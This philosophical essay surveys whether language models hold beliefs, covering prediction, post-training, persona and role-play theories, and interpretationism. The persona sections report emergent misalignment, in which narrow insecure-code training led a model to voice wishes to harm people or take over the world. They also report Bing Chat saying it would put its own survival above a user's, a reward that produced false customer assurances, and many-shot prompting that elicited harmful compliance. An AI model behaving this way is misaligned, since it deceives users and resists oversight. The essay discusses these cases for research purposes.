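| What learning builds | A model of the world, methods of arithmetic | Probably much the same |
| How the hardware does it | Patterns of nerve-cell activity that nobody is aware of | Patterns of numbers that are just as strange |

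Evolution built human brains for reproduction, but a monk can use such a brain to decide on celibacy, and people doing a sum think about steps such as carrying the one, not about sex. They also don't feel that they are predicting anything. Alexander likewise sees no reason why a model doing a sum should be thinking about which tokens tend to follow which.

For the bottom row, he relies on Anthropic research into how Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in its internal activity. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) disputes this sort of evidence, arguing that attempts to interpret AI systems treat statistical artefacts as concrete things.

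The comparison with evolution is a valid counterexample to the inference that if a process selected only for X, what it produced does only X. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet people do many other things. Harper's argument depends on this inference or something close to it.

The comparison with evolution gives much less support to the idea that models think. Selection for reproduction also produced tapeworms and mushrooms, which don't do arithmetic. Since such selection can produce organisms with or without thought, the comparison doesn't show whether next-token prediction has produced thought in models. Alexander himself qualifies his table entry for what a model learns with "probably".

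Alexander also admits that the comparison is "slightly off", because it compares the outer level in humans, evolution, with the inner level in AI, next-token prediction. The corrected version compares next-token prediction in AI with next-sensation prediction in humans, so it depends on predictive coding being true. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning that theory explains, and Alexander describes his own account of how children learn addition as an oversimplification. If the theory is wrong, people aren't next-sensation predictors and the corrected comparison fails, though the original comparison with evolution would still hold. The writer Robert Wright, in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, suggests that training a model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning, in which case the original comparison was more accurate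 than Alexander thinks.

Even if the brain does learn by prediction, a defender of the octopus argument would point out that a person predicts sensations and can be proved wrong by a real tiger, whereas a base model predicts words and can be proved wrong only by more words. Alexander leaves this difference to a later piece. His argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that prediction can't lead to understanding, but it does not affect the argument about form and meaning.

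### Predicting a physicist

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more ambitiously that good prediction requires understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that somewhere on the internet there is a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. They argue that to predict the answer accurately, a system has to predict the silent thoughts, which requires knowing how the professor will interpret the question, what physics the professor knows and how the professor will apply it. They conclude that if the answer is new and the system still predicts it correctly, the system must be able to do novel reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor can.

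Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to record what happened to the patient, but a reader who stops halfway and tries to predict the rest has to work out something about the disease. So predicting the training text can require more ability than its writers had.

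The "must" in the physicist argument is logically too strong. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every remark in a huge database of possible exchanges. Such a machine could give the professor's answer without doing any physics. But nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even without them there would be too many to store. A real model has limited storage, as Millière and Buckner point out, so it has to learn something more compact than a list of answers.

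A larger difficulty is the "if". The argument is about a system that predicts new answers in physics correctly, and whether any given model does so is the very thing that Harper and his critics disagree about. Training rewards partial success, and a model can become quite a good predictor of physicists while knowing little physics. Suppose that the professor's answer has 100 tokens. Grammar and the usual phrasing of such interviews govern 95 of them, and any competent model gives each of these a probability of 0.5. The other five depend on the physics, with four plausible options for each. A model without physics gives the right option 0.25, and a model that works out the physics gives it 0.95. The average cross-entropy losses are then:

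$$L_{\text{without}} = \frac{95(-\ln 0.5)+5(-\ln 0.25)}{100} \approx 0.73$$

$$L_{\text{with}} = \frac{95(-\ln 0.5)+5(-\ln 0.95)}{100} \approx 0.66$$

With these invented numbers, learning the physics reduces the loss by only about 9%. A model that hasn't learned it will sound like a professor and be wrong about physics most of the time. But once the model has mastered the phrasing, it can reduce the loss further only by predicting the five tokens better, so training keeps pushing it towards the physics. Whether it learns the physics depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and whether some shortcut predicts those tokens nearly as well.

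Models may learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle about a boy who survives a car crash that kills his father. The surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son", and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models reliably gave this answer, but in 2024 they also gave it when someone changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. A model that reasons and a model that has learned which answer goes with which story give the same answer to the original riddle, so only the altered version can distinguish them.

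Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such failures. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" because the question is familiar, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Such a mistake shows that a system took a shortcut on one occasion, not that it can only take shortcuts. Right answers to familiar questions and wrong answers to trick questions are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and claims about understanding need tests with new material and careful controls.

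In the physicist argument, the model's output also doesn't show what, if anything, the model takes to be true. If the professor holds a mistaken theory, the best prediction is the mistaken answer. A model that predicts it well has some grasp of what the professor thinks, but may not believe the theory itself.

### What later training changes

Piper mainly objects that Harper's description fits only an early stage of training. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have all had post-training, so in her view they are not simply next-token predictors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued in 2026 that developers no longer train such models only to predict.

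To show the difference, Piper ran the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the text as if it were mid-sentence, inventing a president who had resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current assistant attempts the verse, even though its training text can't contain many examples of history questions answered in iambic pentameter. Piper proposes that it is more accurate to describe assistants as machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will approve of most.

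The demonstration is vivid, but it isn't a fair test of post-training because GPT-2 and Claude also differ in size and training data. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and Piper concedes that it is a very weak predictor. The two versions of Ministral make a better comparison because they are the same model with and without post-training. They also behave very differently, which supports her claim about behaviour but doesn't show that the post-trained version knows more.

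One reader of Piper's article agreed with Harper, replying that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and that almost all the information comes from the base model. Piper instead credits the work done after the base model is trained with almost all of the intelligent behaviour. Neither measures how much each stage contributes. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* suggests that their positions are closer than they sound, because rewards helped in that paper only if the earlier training text already included some worked demonstrations.

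An assistant still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but calling it a "predictor" for that reason doesn't imply that its abilities are limited. A chess program that assigned a probability to every legal move and then picked one would be a "next-move predictor" whether it played like a beginner or a grandmaster.

Piper also argues, less convincingly, that if models could only produce the likeliest text, they couldn't write surprising text on request. A defender of the text-only view can easily reply that after a request for a surprising sentence, a surprising sentence is likely to come next. The example does show that "likely" always means likely in a context, and that a model has to pick up what an instruction asks for to judge what is likely to follow it.

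Yudkowsky and Soares describe reward as adding "steering" to prediction. ChatGPT may well predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it will often steer towards another punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. This is a useful description of what changes, but it doesn't yet justify speaking of belief, since a thermostat also steers a room towards a temperature. Nor does reward always steer towards the truth. In the online-shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, rewarding a model for pleasing customers made it give false assurances far more often. "Approval", in Piper's description, is a different target from accuracy, and how far anyone should trust the result depends greatly on which one the developer rewards.

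Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, partly because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that language models could learn to represent people's mental states, and that this is especially plausible when the reward in post-training comes from a second model that estimates what people prefer. They offer this as a possibility, to show how hard it would be to prove that no such representation exists.

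The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière go further, in an argument that Millière and Buckner summarize. They use a theory on which an internal state represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, and states get their functions from a history of selection. The heart, for example, has the function of pumping because pumping is why hearts survived. Next-token prediction selects for states that help to match text, so it seems to give them functions that concern only words. But training on human preferences can select for factual accuracy. A state that persists because it helped the model get facts right would then have the function of tracking those facts, even if the model had no body or camera.

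If this is right, post-training matters for a reason that Piper doesn't give. But the argument depends on the selection theory of representation, which many philosophers reject, and on the developer rewarding accuracy rather than the appearance of it. Representing the world also isn't enough for having beliefs about it. Millière and Buckner note that models' answers vary across prompts, which remains an objection to crediting them with beliefs even for philosophers who accept that they represent the world.

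Training can also improve results without producing the reasoning it seems to produce. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they outperform models that don't. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little connection with whether the final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. The written steps may therefore not be a record of what the model believed on the way to its answer.

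### New proofs and half a million lines of code

All three arguments show that a system trained on prediction could have come to understand something. What models have done since 2025 is evidence of how much they can do, which is a separate but relevant question.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had written, many of them with machine-checked proofs. Such proofs are written in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the ones before, so fluent but empty text fails. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reported that language models had helped port its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting software means moving it to another language or platform, and errors in one part of the code can easily break another.

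It is very hard to explain either result as recitation. A model can't copy a proof that nobody had written or a ported program that didn't exist yet. The more careful sceptical view, that models only interpolate between familiar examples, is harder to refute. Its defenders could point out that a model porting a program has the original to follow, and that many new theorems are closely related to old ones. But if interpolation can produce new mathematics, saying that models "only" interpolate doesn't imply a low limit on what they can achieve.

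Both examples still warrant some caution. Published successes don't show how many attempts failed, and a model that can try thousands of times against a reliable checker needs less insight per attempt than a person who tries twice. The checker verifies only formal proofs, not manuscripts that lack one, and people still have to judge whether a formal statement expresses the theorem named in its title. Mathematics and programming are also the two fields where developers can most easily reward correct results, so success there is weak evidence about history or medicine.

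The results also do not settle whether a model believes its theorems. A chess computer finds strong moves that no one has ever played, but whether it believes they are strong depends on what belief means. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a chess computer has beliefs on a very permissive account, while on a very demanding one even a system that represents the world might not, because contrary evidence does not cause it the discomfort it typically causes people.

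## The case that a model plays characters and the beliefs are theirs

It is harder to say what would hold a belief with a language model than with a chess computer, because the same model can write lines for a doctor, a pirate and a flat-earther whose opinions conflict. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a model produces the words of a character, or persona, and that any beliefs belong to the character. If they are right, people who ask what the model believes may be asking about the wrong thing.

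### The bare model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which is the trained network by itself, from the system that people use. In his view, someone who gives the bare model "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words tend to come next in public text. To get a conversation, developers add a program that manages the turns and a hidden introduction that presents what follows as a dialogue with a knowledgeable AI.

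In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob understands that Alice is asking and wants to inform her, and he could look at a map if she doubted him. The chatbot can do none of this. Shanahan adds that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. A model may "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but the phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

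The nursery rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a model has only the first kind. A model could predict "Burundi" by drawing on stored information about where countries are. Shanahan also claims that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth, which is another case of the redescription fallacy.

Shanahan's more useful proposal is that belief requires the ability to revise what one holds when the evidence changes. An encyclopedia contains knowledge but believes nothing, because it can't update its own entries. It therefore makes more sense to speak of belief as developers connect a model to sources of evidence. A system that consults Wikipedia is a slightly better candidate for belief than a bare model. One that describes photographs may be better still, although it might say "dog" because it has detected a kennel. Shanahan also considers SayCan,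 a system in which a language model suggested actions for a robot, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to work out which actions were possible. He thought in 2022 that such systems were still too unlike people to be said literally to have beliefs. Current assistants search the web, run code and revise it when a test fails, so they come closer to meeting his requirement than the chatbots he wrote about. This is true only of the whole system, though, and not of the model's weights alone.

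### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to keep using everyday words like "believes". It compares the hidden text before a conversation to the opening of a play, with the model continuing the part of the character that text describes. One can then say that the character believes something without saying that the model does. The paper calls this "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true voice behind the characters.

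Much of this comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Earlier theorists had expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. According to the summary on Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, and the agents and oracles are things they simulate. Similarly, the laws of physics determine how a person moves without having that person's aims.

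Shanahan and colleagues use a guessing game to explain how a model differs from an actor, who usually knows which part he is playing. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it in twenty yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose its answers have established that the object is small, metal and found in most homes. The user gives up, and the chatbot answers that it was a key. If the user regenerates that reply, the answer may be a spoon instead, because the chatbot never had a particular object in mind. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model likewise never settles on one character. It keeps a range of possible characters, which they call a superposition, and each new line narrows that range.

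The game is weaker evidence about current models, because many of them write private notes before they reply. Such a model can write "key" in its notes and stick to it, and Shanahan and colleagues mention this solution. The secret object also differs from most things people ask a chatbot about, because nothing outside the game determines it. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and regenerates the reply twenty times, a capable assistant will say Canberra nearly every time.

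Shanahan and colleagues turn this contrast into a test. A chatbot's answers vary widely across attempts when it is making something up, but it repeats the same mistake when its weights contain wrong information. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France, the 2018 winners, as the champions. A character who lies may also be consistent within one conversation, but the lies change with the listener. A dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so comparing the two conversations reveals the lies.

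"Role Play with Large Language Models" says that the chatbot doesn't literally believe that France are the champions. Yet the paper's test distinguishes invention, honest error and deceit, and people deciding whether to trust someone use the word "belief" largely to make those distinctions.

### From many characters to one assistant

The first assistants were characters described in little detail. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic made a base model act as an assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's message. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay that many AI researchers discussed, argued that such descriptions leave the core of the character undefined, so the model has to make it up. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) replied that people are more like this than they admit. Improvising actors speak as several characters, and on Kind's view even someone speaking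 as "themselves" is speaking as a character they have chosen. If that is right, a speaker can have beliefs while speaking through a character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, have since given the idea its most detailed form in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from what a base model has to do to continue a story. In their example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To write what happens next, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda wrongly believes. They argue that a model learns a vast range of characters this way, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

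The selection works roughly like updating a belief on evidence. After pre-training, many hypotheses about the Assistant are open: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is the response in the training example. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant is a careful helper with probability 0.99 and a saboteur with probability 0.01. When asked for ordinary code, the helper would leave a security hole in 2% of cases and the saboteur in 80%. One training example with a security hole raises the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur from 1% to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. Training adjusts weights rather than carrying out this calculation, but Marks and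 colleagues think the result is similar.

The calculation fits a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues, known as emergent misalignment. They gave a model further training on a narrow task, in which the user made a simple programming request and the model replied with insecure code. Afterwards the model expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On the persona account, the training made the Assistant more like the sort of person who would slip security holes into someone's code. Training on the same code doesn't have this broad effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, which supports this reading. The helper and the saboteur would both write the code if asked, so under the formula the example is no evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

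Another experiment by the same group bears more directly on belief. After being trained to use archaic names for birds, a model could answer other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Nothing in the training was about the number of states. According to the persona account, the training changed only the character, so the model should still say 50 when it plays a modern geography teacher. If the training had erased the right number, the model should get it wrong in any role.

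Researchers also found supporting evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of internal activity became stronger after this kind of training. The model behaved worse when they increased the pattern and better when they reduced it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training brought out an existing type of character. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may read patterns from pre-training more easily than new ones, in which case the evidence favours their theory more than it should.

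### The teacher, the schoolboy and the candidates for belief

Suppose a user asks a model to play a geography teacher and then asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Canberra". In another conversation the user asks it to play a schoolboy who is sure that the biggest city is always the capital, and the same model answers "Sydney". In a third, the user asks for a scene in which the teacher and the boy both answer. Who believes what depends on which thing is supposed to have the beliefs:

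| Candidate | The two separate conversations | The scene with both characters |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer gives contradictory answers | One believer gives contradictory answers |
| One running conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer gives contradictory answers |
| The persona | The teacher and the boy disagree | The teacher and the boy disagree |

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), denies that a model's belief-like states belong to its weights. He calls these states "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons: a model in the abstract is a mathematical function that needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent set of opinions.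 The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle several people's conversations at once.

That leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to a slower one that reasons at length, and Chalmers wants the user to be talking to the same thing throughout. He therefore says the user is talking to the thread, the series of model runs that carry on the conversation one after another.

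Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that no such thing persists. A model runs once for each token, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run with the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more passes from one run to the next. As a model processes a token, its layers store lists of numbers that later runs use. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

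The figures make this reply look more decisive than it is. The same weights reading the same transcript would compute the same numbers again, so the weights and the transcript already determine everything in the links. Beckmann and Butlin could respond that the later steps still use the earlier work, even if the system could redo it. They also use the links to argue against the thread. A second model that takes over a conversation receives the transcript but has to compute its own numbers, so on their view it is a new candidate for a mind.

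They also take seriously the idea that the persona is the believer, whether that means the persona within one conversation or the same persona across all the conversations in which a given model produces it. When the teacher and the boy share a scene, only a persona view gives each of them one consistent opinion. But fictional characters have beliefs only in a manner of speaking. People describe what Sherlock Holmes believes without thinking that he is a real believer.

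But contradictory answers don't have to come from contradictory beliefs. A novelist who knows that the capital is Canberra can still have the boy say "Sydney". Marks and colleagues make a related point about a character who says that water boils at 50°C. Either the author meant the character to be wrong, or the author didn't know the right temperature. To find out which applies to the boy, one can end the story and ask the model the question plainly. If the answer is now "Canberra", the mistake was the boy's, and if it is still "Sydney", the mistake is in the weights.

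A defender of the persona view will say that the plain answer also comes from a character, the Assistant, which is a fair objection to treating it as the model's own opinion. But the model can write both parts and have the teacher correct the boy, so the information that Canberra is the capital must be stored in the weights before any conversation begins. A person's beliefs persist during sleep in a similar way. What the user says about her sister in Perth, however, is available only in that conversation. Different beliefs may therefore have different owners, if they have owners at all.

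Some researchers accept that there may be no single right candidate. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels for counting language models, and *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that the model, the instance and the persona are all coherent places to draw an AI's boundary. This matters little for the capital of Australia, since a user can say which candidate she means, but it matters more when someone reports that "the model believes" something based on a single conversation.

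### If the character never changes

The strongest reason to doubt the role-play account is that most people only ever talk to one character. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they said that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down with further training. Companies now carefully train a single assistant, and Anthropic has written a long document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Suppose an actor played the same doctor every day for thirty years, saw real patients and got the diagnoses right. Someone who told the patients that he was only playing a doctor would be right, but the patients would learn very little about his diagnoses.

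"Only playing" also implies a contrast with what the performer really thinks. An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round. If a model does nothing but role-play, it has no such opinions of its own, and "only" loses its usual meaning. Shanahan and colleagues can still contrast the model with a person, but then they need an independent argument that the character's states fall short of belief. They do accept that role-play has real effects. For example, someone who sends money to a chatbot playing a fraudster still loses the money.

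The reply is that the character is less stable than the objection assumes, and that we can predict when it will change by thinking of it as a character. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity along which the Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. Pushing the activity the other way makes a model stop presenting itself as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in base models. Emotional conversations can make a model drift along it without anyone directly altering the model's internal activity. Filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can also make a model comply with them. In April 2026, nostalgebraist suggested that assistant personas seem to be getting less coherent, but described the post as subjective observations. A model's assertions can therefore change during a long conversation, and its political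 answers can change when a prompt assigns it a role.

The idea that a model plays characters also explains some odd mistakes. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Such mistakes are more natural for a program that builds its assistant partly out of human characters than for one with accurate information about itself.

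Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the model's behavior the character explains. In one view, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. If the first view were right, the Assistant's beliefs could be a poor guide to what the model would do.

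Their theory may also be hard to refute. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed in its private reasoning that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then apologized and said that it does. Few human characters behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play someone who is well informed but also says no to simple arithmetic questions, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be correct, but the theory could explain any failure to resemble a person as a bad performance.

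So the objection gives good reason to drop the word "only", but not the word "character". Knowing that an assistant is a persona helps predict its errors and lapses, but it doesn't show that the persona has no beliefs. Marks and colleagues in fact recommend reasoning about the Assistant's beliefs and goals much as one would about a person's.

### "I have no beliefs"

Many people settle the question by asking the chatbot, which may say that as an AI it has no beliefs. How much this shows depends on how likely the sentence would be in either case:

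$$\frac{P(\text{beliefs} \mid \text{sentence})}{P(\text{no beliefs} \mid \text{sentence})} = \frac{P(\text{beliefs})}{P(\text{no beliefs})} \times \frac{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{beliefs})}{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{no beliefs})}$$

Suppose a developer has trained a model to give this reply 95% of the time. The training would have that effect whether or not the model has beliefs, so the last fraction is 0.95 divided by 0.95, or 1, and the reply is not evidence either way. The opposite sentence is no better as evidence, since a base model will readily write "I believe" because people write it constantly.

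In 2023, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, told Shanahan and colleagues that its use of "I" was a linguistic convention and not a sign of self-awareness. The same year, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of the same model, told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The companies had trained and prompted their systems differently, so the difference between these replies is weak evidence that the systems' inner lives differed.

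Training an assistant to deny having mental states can also have side effects. Marks and colleagues discuss the case of emotions. Most people would suspect that a warm and personable human who denied having any feelings was hiding them, and training on such denials may likewise lead a model to portray its character as hiding feelings. They don't discuss denials of belief, but an assistant that regularly corrects its users and then says it has no views invites a similar suspicion. They consider a stock reply in which the assistant says that the matter is unclear and that its developers trained it to say so, which would at least be accurate about where the reply came from.

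The denial also can't be both sincere and true, because anyone who sincerely says "I have no beliefs" is expressing a belief. The sentence might still be true of a chatbot, but then the chatbot isn't sincerely asserting it, so the user can't accept it on the chatbot's word. A denial would be better evidence if the developers had kept the whole subject out of the model's training, but that would be difficult because people have been arguing in print for decades about whether machines can believe anything.

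## The case that belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, and tests of it

A chatbot's own word can't show whether it has beliefs, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour or its internal workings. Interpretationists think behaviour is enough. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed this view from the 1970s onwards. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, quotes an exact version that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave in 2025: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it has them and is rational.

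If that is right, "there is no belief behind the words" is a claim about prediction, and researchers can test it.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give an example of such a prediction. Someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is true of Lu. The model answers that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Anyone who supposes that the model believes Lu is a French history professor can easily guess its next answer. In principle an engineer could explain each word from the training data and the weights, but nobody could use that explanation to predict what the model will say next.

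Attributing beliefs to a model can help us predict its answers even when it makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If it instead said the office was in Chicago, and was equally inconsistent about everything else, attributing beliefs to it would no longer help us predict its answers, and an interpretationist would stop doing so.

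The main argument for judging belief by behaviour is that people have always done so. They attributed beliefs to one another correctly while holding wildly false ideas about the brain, and they would presumably do the same for an alien that acted like a person but had nothing like a brain. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, adds the practical reason that people want to know what a friend believes so they can tell what she will do, feel and conclude. Her brain's wiring matters to them only because it supports those things.

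Schwitzgebel is not quite an interpretationist, because he counts feelings as part of belief. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous not only refuses to wear them but feels revolted at the sight of them. Whether a language model believes anything then depends partly on whether it is conscious, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. For the meantime he proposes the word "belief\*", with an asterisk, for the behavioural part alone. Roughly, a model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if:

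- it consistently says so when asked;
- it often says so, or something that fits, when another question depends on it;
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know, and rarely denies what plainly follows from it;
- it combines it with its other beliefs\* to reach new conclusions;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it receives new evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. That model is now old, but the conditions remain useful, partly because a model could meet the stability condition without meeting the others, or vice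 versa.

Chalmers's "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Researchers need some such word to do their work. In Jessica's satirical sketch *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker on medical decisions by language models says "beliefs", meets objections, retreats to "subjective distributions", then to "pseudo-probability vectors", and runs out of time before presenting any results. The speaker's best reply is that people's reported beliefs are also unstable and often fail to explain their decisions. Several commenters still sided with the audience, because the word "belief" encourages the public to treat a program as a person.

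### Libraries and librarians

People who deny that models have beliefs need another explanation of what the models do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, it passes on what people have written and adds no thoughts of its own. Like Shanahan's encyclopedia, a library contains information but believes none of it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, from which a walker can learn about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing.

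Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view against the objection that libraries don't write new sentences. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and perhaps new, but it has a meaning. The program took the name from people who used it for Plato, and the structure from the person who wrote the original sentence. Language models do something similar on a much larger scale. Their text makes sense because their training text did, and if developers trained them on gibberish, they would produce gibberish. So a new and meaningful sentence doesn't prove that anything in the machine meant it. Their account is also an alternative to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion that the outputs have no literal meaning.

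New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and use it to describe them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. On the standard theory, a new name refers to somebody because the person who introduces it intends it to. This is easy to explain if the model has intentions, but otherwise the intention must have come from some human being.

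There are several candidates, and Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each:

- *The people who rated answers in post-training.* Base models have had no such ratings, and they can probably do the task too.
- *The developers.* *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains the names a model uses by its designers' intentions. But suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre only when the chatbot team's copy wrote it.
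- *The user who wrote the prompt.* A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

The user seems the best of these, because in the actual experiment somebody did ask for a new name for a real person. The reply about random prompts depends on an intuition about a case that never happens. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the problem is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. They also have some sympathy with a simpler solution, denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

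### Is the standard too cheap?

Judging belief by behaviour may let too many things pass the test. ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a therapist by turning people's sentences back into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that on Chalmers's definition ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it talks to. To Congdon, ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in kind rather than degree, and a theory that puts both in the same category is missing something.

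Lederman and Mahowald answer that behaviour is "well explained" only if the explanation makes accurate predictions, makes them across a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. An ancient thinker might have said that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. That explanation is easy to use but predicts nothing, since nobody can tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. Somebody who knows that ELIZA matches phrases against a list can predict its replies, including its blunders, better than somebody who credits it with curiosity. So ELIZA has no desires, even if it fools someone for an hour.

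This deals with ELIZA, but it makes a system's beliefs depend on which other explanations are available. Suppose researchers found a short recipe that predicted a language model's answers better than attributing beliefs to it did. An interpretationist would then have to say that the model had never had beliefs. Few people would accept that conclusion about a neighbour, even if neuroscience became better at predicting the neighbour's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald expect that detailed accounts of a model's workings will stay as unwieldy as detailed accounts of the brain. They may be right, but that is a prediction about what future research will find.

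They accept the rest of the charge. On their view, rabbits, spiders and fish probably have beliefs, and having them requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. A reader with a more demanding notion of belief can agree with all of this and use the word differently. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein use a stricter test, looking for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

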